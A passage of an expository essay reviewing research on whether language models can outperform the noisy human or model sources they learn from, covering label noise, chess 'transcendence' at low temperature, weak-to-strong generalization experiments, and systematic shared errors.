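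A model can memorize some wrong answers and still learn the general rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of them with wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the problems whose training answer was wrong, judging by the first digit, although it had never received the correct answers to them. After about 5,000 steps it began to memorize the wrong answers. By the end it reproduced them and still solved almost all new problems. Even then, its middle layers often held the correct sum before the last layer replaced it with the memorized answer. Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse eventually as the share of wrong answers rises.

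Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, raised the share of wrong training answers to 80 per cent. Their task was addition on a "clock" with 113 hours, and each training problem appeared with only one answer, right or wrong. The network therefore couldn't average several answers to the same problem, and any averaging had to happen across problems that obey the same rule. It answered new problems poorly, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, its accuracy on new problems became nearly perfect. The network had learned the rule, but memorized errors had masked it. It also fitted the wrong answers slightly before the right ones, so the order that Arpit and colleagues observed is not universal.

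Storage capacity is probably the main limit on how much language models can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. In the paper's experiments, models memorized individual texts until they reached this capacity, then increasingly learned general patterns. The paper mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At that rate, the model could store about 29 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every 500 tokens. It could still memorize passages that recur often, but it could not store most of the web's errors individually.

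### How far web text meets the conditions

Recovering the right answer from noisy examples depends on four assumptions:

1. The mistakes are independent of one another.
2. For each question, the right answer is more common than any particular wrong answer.
3. There are enough examples that bear on each question.
4. The learner can represent the true rule, and its training can find it.

A network's ability to represent the rule is probably the smallest obstacle to learning it. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a simple two-layer network can fit any set of labels once it has somewhat more than two parameters per example. Training is less certain to find the true rule, as parity shows.

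A learner needs fewer examples per question when many questions share a rule. In Angluin and Laird's analysis, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so choosing among a million rules takes roughly twice as many examples as choosing among a thousand. Every correct sum on the web is evidence for the same addition procedure, but you can't infer one minor official's birthplace from another's, so each birthplace needs its own pages. If three independent pages address a yes/no question and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78 per cent of the time. It would take about 25 such pages to reach 98 per cent, and many facts appear on only one or two.

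Errors on websites are clearly not independent. Websites copy from each other, and their writers rely on the same reference works and share the same misconceptions. A hundred pages that repeat one encyclopedia's mistake provide no more evidence than the encyclopedia alone, so the number of pages overstates the evidence, sometimes enormously.

When many people know the answer to a question and only some get it wrong, as with the capital of Australia, the most common answer is probably right. The most common answer is wrong when the question is subject to a popular misconception or when nobody has answered it correctly. How far a model can surpass the best human therefore depends on why that person makes mistakes. If the best radiologist misreads 5 per cent of scans through lapses of attention, and equally good colleagues lapse on different scans, a model that learns from all of them could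 beat every one. If they all misread the same 5 per cent because they mistake a harmless shadow for a tumour, the model will learn to make that mistake too.

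## Chess and fact-learning models that beat every source they learned from

Premise 1 faces a harder test when a model has to beat the best of several sources that know something about the task, rather than randomly assigned labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues define this outcome precisely, prove when it can and cannot happen, and test for it in chess.

### Why an exact copy cannot win

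The definition starts with k experts who all answer the same kinds of question. An expert may answer one question differently on different days, so each expert counts as a set of probabilities. In a given position, for example, a chess player might move the queen 70 per cent of the time and a rook 30 per cent of the time. Each answer earns a reward, which could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the chance of winning after a chess move. Let R(fᵢ) be expert i's average reward over a set of test questions, and R(f̂) the average reward of a model trained on all the experts' answers. Transcendence occurs when

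R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

The model therefore has to earn more on average than the best expert.

The paper's Proposition 1 shows that a perfect imitator never beats the best expert it learned from. Suppose three players find the best move 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time. An ideal predictor of their games gives each move the average of the three players' probabilities, so it finds the best move 50 per cent of the time, less often than the strongest player. In general, the imitator's reward, R(f̂), is the average of the experts' rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. More data or a bigger model would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit anything.

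The proof also assumes that every expert supplies an equal share of the answers to every question. Real writers do not, and Zhang and colleagues note that the result may fail without this assumption.

### What lowering the temperature changes

Software can adjust the probabilities a model learned before choosing an answer. It usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at temperatures close to 0 the model almost always chooses the most probable answer.

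Suppose a player in a position with four possible moves picks one at random 40 per cent of the time and otherwise plays the best move. The random picks are split evenly among the four moves, so the best move has a probability of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and each of the others has a probability of 0.1. A model that has learned these probabilities plays the best move 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, as often as the player does. At a temperature near 0 it almost always plays the best move, even though it never learned from anyone who did.

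Suppose that 60 per cent of players choose the same wrong move and the other 40 per cent play the best one. A model that always picks the most probable move will then err every time, while one that copied the players faithfully would err only 60 per cent of the time.

| Temperature | Best move chosen when slips are random | Best move chosen when 60% share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 45% |
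| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

In general, sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if a model that always chose the most probable answer would beat the best expert (Proposition 2). Always choosing the most probable answer amounts to a vote among the experts in which the most popular answer wins, even without a majority.

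Voting can also correct people who are usually wrong, as long as they go wrong in different ways. Suppose two players each find the best move 40 per cent of the time. Each has one mistake they make the rest of the time, and the two mistakes are different. A low-temperature copy of either player would always err. A model trained on both gives the best move a probability of 40 per cent and each mistake 30 per cent, so at low temperature it chooses the best move. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar with artificial data. Five simulated experts sorted 10,000 examples into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the true rule. The trained model beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

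Specialists can complement each other too. Suppose one player knows openings, another knows endgames, and each picks at random among four moves outside their speciality. On a test with equal numbers of both, each player finds the best move 62.5 per cent of the time. A model trained equally on both players gives the best move a probability of 62.5 per cent in every position and each alternative 12.5 per cent, so at a low temperature it is always right. This works only if the guesses are random. If the endgame player always chooses the same bad move in an opening position, the model gives that move the same probability as the best one.

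### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tried this on human data with ChessFormer, a set of language models with 50 million parameters each. They trained the models on game records from Lichess, a free chess website, drawn from about a billion games played between January and October 2023. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each learned to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

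The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. They had already estimated those levels' Lichess ratings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 from games against other programs. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The temperatures ranged from 0.001 to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although elsewhere in the paper the rating for the 1000 model is nearer 1450. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a 450-point lead is expected to score about 93 per cent against an opponent, and a player with a 200-point lead about 76 per cent. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it.

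The comparison between temperatures makes this result more convincing. About a quarter of blitz games on Lichess end because a player runs out of time, according to Badanin (2026) in *CHSM8*. ChessFormer never runs out of time, which gives it an advantage over players whose ratings include such losses. But it had that advantage at every temperature and passed the cap only at low ones.

Most of the gain from lowering the temperature came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games played at a temperature of 0.001 by the model trained on the weakest players. In each position they sampled 100 moves at a temperature of 1, and they used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every move. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance from 37.8 to about 40 per cent, but in some positions it rose by more than five percentage points. Weak players often play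 reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, so fixing a few moves can change the result of a game. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and the model converges on the only reply that avoids heavy losses as the temperature falls.

The model still played poorly by engine standards. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice 30 per cent of the time at the lowest temperature and 23 per cent at a temperature of 1.

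Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the models' scores. This supports the idea that low temperature removes noise, but it does not show transcendence, because nobody compared the models with the people who wrote their training text.

### Why the strongest players' model did not improve

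Zhang and colleagues say the model with the 1500 cap failed to improve because its data was less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does the same. Voting removes random slips but cannot supply knowledge that most voters lack.

They checked this by measuring how varied people's moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Their measure, normalized entropy, is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. It was highest among players rated up to 1000 and lowest among those rated up to 1500, as the explanation predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because such common positions leave out most of the middle game and the measure does not distinguish varied mistakes from varied good moves.

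All three models ended up near 1500, so another possible explanation is that a small model playing without seeing the board can do no better, whatever it learns from. Badanin's results count against this. Badanin played public chess models against a version of Stockfish set to a nominal rating of 2000, limiting every model to legal moves. The ChessFormer with the 1500 cap rated 1733, and Chess-GPT, a model of about the same size that also learns from games written as text, rated 1873. These ratings are on the engine's own scale, so they don't show whether ChessFormer would now pass 1500 on Lichess. But the difference between the two models suggests that their size and format allow stronger play, and that something in the data or the training limited ChessFormer. Nobody appears to have directly replicated the ChessFormer experiment, and Badanin's matches are the closest thing to a repeat.

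An earlier project found the same effect in a different kind of model. The developers of Maia trained nine networks on Lichess games, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each network plays above the level it learned from. They compare playing Maia 1100 to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They include the 1500 and 1900 networks in this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that voting stops helping at 1500. The two projects are only loosely comparable, since Maia works from the board position and learned from narrow bands of players. Anderson and colleagues also do not give the size of the gain.

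Maia also shows that people share many mistakes. When someone blunders as badly as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. In one position, the Maia networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move. A model trained on weaker players' games would choose that move too, and lowering its temperature would only make it choose the move more often.

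### Three ways to combine sources

Researchers cannot control what each chess player knows, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, built an artificial world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, connected by some 54,500 facts. They had a language model invent the names so that GPT-2, which they trained in most of the experiments, could not have learned any of the facts beforehand. Simulated sources, each with its own set of beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers then tested whether the trained model could complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is". They used this world to separate three ways a model can beat all its sources, each of which depends on a different property of the data.

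**Denoising** works when the sources all cover the same questions and their mistakes are independent. In this experiment, each source had a fixed share of the facts right. In the rest, the researchers replaced one of the two names with a random name of the same type, such as another country or person. With 100 sources that each had 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20 per cent.

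About four in five statements in that training data were false. As with the randomly labelled digits, the right answer was still more common than any particular wrong one. On average, 20 of the 100 sources answer a given question correctly. If the other 80 spread their mistakes over 200 possible countries, each wrong country gets less than one vote on average. With only a few sources, though, a wrong answer can be the most common by chance.

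**Selection** drops the assumption that everyone contributes equally to every topic. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60 per cent. If each writes 90 per cent of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that copies the text exactly is right 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent of the time. The model therefore beats both of them at a temperature of 1. Proposition 1 rules this out only when sources contribute equally.

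For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model copying the mixture can beat both only if the average of

(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)

over the test questions is positive. Here rₐ is the reward that source a earns on a question and gₐ is the share of the text on that question that a wrote. In other words, whoever writes more about a topic must tend to be the more accurate about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A source that is better at everything and also writes more satisfies it, yet mixing in the weaker source's text can only pull the model below the better one.

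In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each source knowledge of 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts, concentrated in some areas. They also varied how strictly the sources kept to areas they knew. At the strictest setting, a source never wrote about areas in which it knew nothing, and at the loosest it wrote down a fifth of the facts it came across in those areas. With enough sources, the model came close to perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, and its accuracy rose the more strictly the sources kept to their own areas.

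Selection can even overcome a mistake that most people share. If 60 per cent of people believe the same wrong answer and everyone writes equally often, the wrong answer makes up most of the text. But if the 40 per cent who know the right answer each write twice as much as the others, the right answer makes up 57 per cent of it. The people who are wrong may write the most, however, as with Cunningham's astrologers. The experiment did not test that case, or even the milder one in which sources write as much outside their expertise as within it.

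**Generalization**, which resembles Cunningham's interpolation, concerns questions that no single source can answer. One of the paper's examples asks which award the screenwriter of a fictional work received. One source might identify the screenwriter and another might list the award. Abreu and colleagues used a larger model for this, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. They trained it on single facts from all the sources and on up to 80,000 two-step facts, each combining two facts from the same source. They then tested it on two-step questions that required combining facts from different sources.

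With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly. The shortcut of naming the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20 per cent. Describing the single facts in more varied language raised the model's score to 37 per cent, while rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so in most cases it had both facts needed for the answer but failed to combine them.

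The paper's theory would have predicted a better result. A learner that prefers the simplest explanation of its data should stop memorizing two-step answers individually when they outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of learning to combine facts. There were 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, so such a learner would have combined facts unless doing so added a lot of complexity. The real model combined facts only some of the time.

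The model's accuracy rose sharply, to above 60 per cent, when it could write down the intermediate step, naming the screenwriter before the award. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because some source can now answer the question at each step.

The training data in this experiment was incomplete but contained nothing false, so the model went beyond what any source knew without having to overcome errors. The experiment therefore bears more on Lee's argument about gaps in the data than on the argument about mistakes.

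### From beating every source to beating every person

Like the experiment with mislabelled digits, the chess and denoising experiments show that premise 1 does not always hold, but they do not settle whether the same effect could produce a superhuman model.

A rating of 1500 is modest. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that Lichess starts new players at 1500 and that only about 10 per cent of players have blitz ratings above 2000. ChessFormer beat every player it learned from because the researchers had left out the better players. A superhuman model would have to beat the best players alive, so researchers could not leave anyone out, and the ChessFormer results suggest that the gain shrinks as the sources improve. The gain was 450 to 500 points when the source players' ratings were capped at 1000, about 200 at 1300 and zero at 1500.

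Results from stronger human games also suggest that copying human moves is not enough to match players near the top. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, Allie, trained on 91 million human games and the players' ratings so it could be asked to play like someone rated 2500. Such players are in the top 0.4 per cent on Lichess. Even when Allie always chose its most probable move, it did much worse against them than a version that also searched ahead, trying an average of 50 continuations per move. With search, Allie played them evenly. It had learned only from human games, but search also uses the rules of chess to work out which positions can follow.

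Badanin trained models to imitate individual champions, starting with a model trained on more than a billion games between players rated at least 1800, and then on games by players rated at least 2200. This base model had a rating of 1890 on the engine's scale. Badanin then trained a separate copy on the games of each of 14 top players. The copy trained on Magnus Carlsen's games had a rating of 1903, which is within the margin of error of the base model's rating and far below Carlsen's strength. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games came to resemble its player most, but its rating fell by about 40 points. All these models chose their most probable move, so a low temperature did not close the gap between the copies and the players.

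Size does not explain the shortfall. Badanin's copies have 166 million parameters, but a network with 9 million that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves reached a rating of 2403 on the same scale. Human games do not limit a model to about 1900 either, since Maia-3, which learned to predict human moves, reached 2271. One likely reason for the shortfall is that a game record contains a champion's moves but not the calculation behind them, and a few thousand games are too few for a model to work it out.

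Outside chess, a vote among its sources might make a model better than every person, as with the radiologists who make mistakes on different scans. The world of the denoising experiment contained only its 100 sources, so a model that beat each of them was superhuman in that world. In top-level chess, the experts' remaining mistakes are more likely to involve moves that nobody understands yet, so a vote is less likely to correct them.

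Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing noise offers no evidence that a model can find novel solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising". A vote can only choose an answer that some of the voters already give. Two-step facts go a little further, because no source had stated them, but they still followed from what the sources had stated. Abreu and colleagues exclude the remaining case, which they call skill discovery, from their taxonomy.

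## Students trained by weaker teachers

The chess and fact-learning models needed several sources whose mistakes differed. A model can also beat a single source that makes the same mistakes every time, if it starts with abilities the source lacks. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. One model, the teacher, labels examples and gets some of them wrong. A more capable model, the student, trains on those labels and ends up more accurate than the labels.

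Suppose a small model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, mostly by looking for words such as "good" and "dull", so it mislabels "not nearly as good as the book" as favourable. A large language model has already learned to tell praise from complaint, because the difference helps it predict how a review will continue. When it is fine-tuned on the small model's labels, they only have to indicate that the task is to identify praise, and labels that are right four times out of five can do that.

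The large model could also fit the labels by using the same words as the small one, and then it would repeat the small model's mistakes. Which of the two methods it learns depends on what it learned before and how long it trains.

### GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its name. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor.

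They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with good supervision. This third result serves as a ceiling, and the main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

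If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60 per cent and recover none of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task.

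| Task | What the model had to do | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Choose between two answers | Typically about half, with a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
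| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Predict which reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of models. But the results were poor on reward modelling, the task closest to what Burns and colleagues cared about. A reward model supplies the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so they concluded that such training would probably work badly for superhuman models without new methods.

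Two simple changes each helped on some tasks but not all. One was to add a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The other, which helped in chess, was to use a series of models, each teaching a slightly larger one.

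The students did pick up some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before it had gone through all the examples once. It could not have memorized labels it had not yet seen, so it must have been learning the pattern in the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share recovered on the language benchmarks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Although larger students had more capacity to copy their teachers' errors, they agreed with those errors less often than smaller students did.

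### Later attempts to recover the rest

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes work at Anthropic on the same problem with two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude then spent five days proposing and testing their own methods, and the best method recovered 97 per cent.

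Several of the agents' methods used the student to correct the teacher. One method, which recovered 93 per cent, searched the student's internal activations for a pattern that gave the same judgement of two replies when their order was swapped. It then gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with it.

The 97 per cent probably overstates what weak labels can do alone. The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct answers guided their search. The best method also transferred to mathematics and code, but another transferred to mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the margin of error.

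### Which errors a student inherits

According to theorists, the student outperforms its teacher because it reproduces only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent.

Suppose that the price of a house depends only on whether the house is large or small. Teacher A exaggerates the difference, pricing large houses £10,000 too high and small ones £10,000 too low. It also adds £20,000 if the front door is red and subtracts £20,000 if it is not. The student can represent the size of a house but not the colour of its door, so it must give all large houses one price and all small houses another. It fits the teacher's prices best by using their average for each size. Half of the houses of each size have red doors, so the door errors cancel in those averages.

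Teacher B makes the same two mistakes with the amounts reversed, £20,000 for size and £10,000 for the door. The table gives every error in units of £10,000.

| House | Teacher A | Student of A | Teacher B | Student of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, red door | +3 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Large, other door | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Small, red door | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Small, other door | −3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
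| Average squared error | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Both teachers have an average squared error of 5, which consists of one part of 1 and another of 4. Teacher A's student filters out the larger part, leaving an error of 1, while Teacher B's student inherits the larger part and is left with an error of 4.

The door errors follow a rule, so collecting more of the teacher's labels would not remove them. If the student cannot represent that rule, filtering can remove such errors even though averaging repeated labels from one source cannot.

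The example assumes that the student can represent the true prices. If it cannot, it has an additional error, which would remain even with perfect labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a case in which this error is 2. The two students then have errors of 3 and 6, and the second is worse than its teacher, whose error is 5. In general, this kind of student beats its teacher only if it filters out more error than it adds.

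When the student adds no error of its own, its disagreement with the teacher measures its improvement over the teacher. Teacher A's student differs from the labels by 2 on every house, so the squared difference is 4, and the student's error is also 4 lower than the teacher's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of result to models that output probabilities, proving that under certain assumptions the student's advantage is at least as large as the disagreement. It also notes that the student can lose this advantage by training too long on the weak labels.

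A large language model can represent door colours and almost anything else, so it filters out very little. The order in which it learns things matters more. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed this with simple image-recognition networks. In an example adapted from the paper, a weak teacher recognises dogs by their faces and can only guess when a picture shows only a tail. Many pictures show both. The teacher labels these correctly because of the face, and the student learns from them that tails also indicate dogs. It can then classify the tail-only pictures that the teacher gets wrong half the time. Given enough data, the student's error on new pictures fell almost to zero while its answers still differed from many of the teacher's labels. When training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose nearly to the teacher's level.

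### Choosing between equally accurate teachers

The two house-pricing teachers are equally accurate and make errors of the same sizes, but one is far more useful to the student. Li and Cai prove that this can happen quite generally. Knowing exactly how large the teachers' errors are, and how strongly those errors are correlated, is not enough to predict how well a student will do. Giving more weight to the more accurate teachers can also be a serious mistake, because a student may do better with a teacher whose large errors it filters out than with one whose small errors it inherits.

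More data without correct answers does not help with the choice. A list of houses without sale prices shows where the two students disagree, but not which is closer to the truth. Li and Cai make this precise with two imaginary worlds that have the same inputs, teachers' labels and resulting students, but different correct answers. The first teacher's student does better than its teacher in one world and worse in the other. Any method that uses no correct answers will misjudge whether the student improves on its teacher at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however much unlabelled data it has.

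A few correct labels are enough to close the gap. With two teachers, the choice between their students depends on one unknown quantity, roughly whether the truth is nearer to one student or the other. With more teachers there are more such quantities, but always fewer than the number of teachers, however complicated the student is. The expected loss from choosing badly shrinks in proportion to the number of correct labels. Li and Cai also simulated deciding, for every teacher at once, whether a student would improve on it, with a 10 per cent chance of any mistake. For independent cases, this took 175 correct labels with 2 teachers and 749 with 256 teachers. When the cases were duplicates of one another, about 100 labels were enough.

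These results hold for squared error and for linear learners. A learner is linear if training it on the average of two teachers' labels produces the average of the students that each teacher would produce alone. Fine-tuning all the weights of a language model is not linear, and Li and Cai ran all their experiments on artificial data. They leave open how often a more accurate teacher fails to be a more useful one in practice. Still, the analysis suggests that a small amount of correct data can be very valuable alongside a large amount of flawed data, and needing some correct data is a much weaker requirement than needing all the data to be perfect.

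### What each model contributes

Burns and colleagues mainly saw the teacher as drawing out what the student already knew. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the teacher can also contribute knowledge. Goel and colleagues paired each of four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used.

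| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the teacher or the student trained on correct labels got right | 89.2% |

These teachers were weaker only in size. They had already trained on the tasks and were more accurate than the untrained students. By Burns and colleagues' measure, the students recovered a little under half of the gap, about the same share as GPT-4 did.

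To separate the two contributions, Goel and colleagues looked at questions on which the teacher and the student trained on correct labels disagreed. When the teacher was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was still right 71.9 per cent of the time, so it must have drawn on its own knowledge. When the teacher was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the teacher, though some may be luck, since the benchmarks that Burns and colleagues assembled offer only two answers per question.

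Students also gained more when their mistakes differed more from their teachers'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy between the models. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody has a way to make one model's mistakes less similar to another's without also changing its abilities.

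*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses simple mathematical models to identify three ways a student can outperform its teacher. Two of them involve regularization, a penalty on large weights that discourages a model from fitting noise.

- **Correcting too little regularization.** If the teacher's penalty was too small, its labels carry over some of the noise in its own training data. A student with a suitable penalty can smooth part of this out. If the teacher's penalty was already optimal or too large, the student can never win this way.
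- **Using a better-suited penalty.** A student may penalize some weights more than others in a way that fits the task. It can then beat even a teacher whose single penalty was tuned perfectly. The better penalty could come from the student's design or from its pretraining.
- **Combining easy and hard features.** Some features are easy to learn but specific to one task, while others are hard to learn but useful for many tasks. A pretrained student can take the easy ones from the teacher and keep the hard ones from pretraining, even if the teacher could never have learned them.

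Correcting the teacher's regularization needs no outside knowledge, but it only repairs bad tuning. In Moniri and Hassani's model, a teacher with the right penalty would already make the best possible use of its training data, so the student cannot do better than that teacher. Combining easy and hard features has no such limit, but the hard features have to come from somewhere other than the teacher's labels.

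### How much depends on pretraining

GPT-4 was more accurate than the labels it was fine-tuned on, but that does not refute premise 1, because those labels were a tiny part of its training data, which also included a large part of the web. Burns and colleagues think it very likely that the pretraining data contained questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their benchmarks, which consists of simple science questions. They also found that on many tasks the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels, so the models already had much of the ability before fine-tuning.

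Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how the effect depends on pretraining. Their students were published copies of two open models, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at intervals during pretraining. The labels came from versions of these models with about 1 billion parameters. The task was to predict which replies people would judge more helpful or less harmful. Only a simple classifier on top of each student's fixed weights learned from the labels, so the student's understanding of language had to come from pretraining.

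The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia, did no better than their teachers. As pretraining went on, the students' accuracy rose past the teacher's and then levelled off. On one of the data sets, about 90 per cent of the variation in the students' results was explained by how well a simple classifier could read the correct answers from Pythia's activations.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the effect requires pretraining in language models, though they grant that it can in theory occur without pretraining in special settings. The example with dogs' faces and tails is one such setting. That student began with random weights and had only the teacher's labels to learn from, so it improved using flawed data alone. It needed many pictures in which the easy and hard clues appeared together, and a design that could represent tails. This case is a counterexample in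 principle to premise 1, unlike the experiments with pretrained language models.

Those experiments do show that the labels in the last stage of training need not be correct. A model that predicted Brahe's journal well enough would have abilities beyond Brahe's. If pretraining can give a model abilities beyond those of the people who wrote its text, human labels that contain mistakes might be enough to bring those abilities out.

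One objection to this evidence is that none of the "strong" students was superhuman. GPT-4 recovered abilities that people already have and had written about at length. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman abilities may be harder to draw out, because a model would not have seen them demonstrated. In reward modelling, the correct answer is by definition the one human raters preferred, so the test could not have detected superhuman judgement in a student.

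Burns and colleagues answered part of this objection with an experiment on images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students had learned from unlabelled pictures. The students became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, although their pretraining included no examples of the task. However, the task was recognising objects in photographs, which people do well.

The results might also be less favourable with human teachers, because GPT-4's pretraining taught it to predict people's mistakes but not specifically to imitate small language models. Larger students had trouble reproducing their teachers' errors. If people supplied the labels, the student might find it easier to learn what a person would answer than what is true.

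## Shared and systematic errors

The same problem can arise in pretraining if many writers share a mistake, and the argument for perfect data is strongest in such cases. Until the 1980s, medical textbooks generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall then showed that a bacterium causes most of them. If a language model had been trained only on medical text from 1975, almost every source would have given it the wrong explanation. More text would have made things worse, just as enlarging a jury makes a wrong verdict more likely when each juror is more often wrong than right.

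An error is systematic if someone who sees the question can predict the mistake. A pupil who believes that a(b + c) equals ab + c will expand 3(2x + 5) as 6x + 5 every time. A careless pupil might write 6x + 14 or 5x + 15, and nobody can predict which. If a mistake follows a rule that is too complicated for a model to learn, the mistake is random for that model.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

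In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much predictability matters by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems and no other text. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

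Krestnikov then divided the probability a model gave to the correct solution by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error-generating program could have written. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50 per cent, because half of the training solutions for each problem were correct.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | Correct share if only the random error in the data counts |
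|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 65.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 76.0% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 80.3% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 77.6% |

At 86 million parameters, the models gave higher probabilities to correct solutions than to solutions with random errors, but not than to solutions that followed the consistent false rule. The scores for the false rule were slightly below 50 per cent mainly because its solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share at 86 million parameters was 49.3 per cent.

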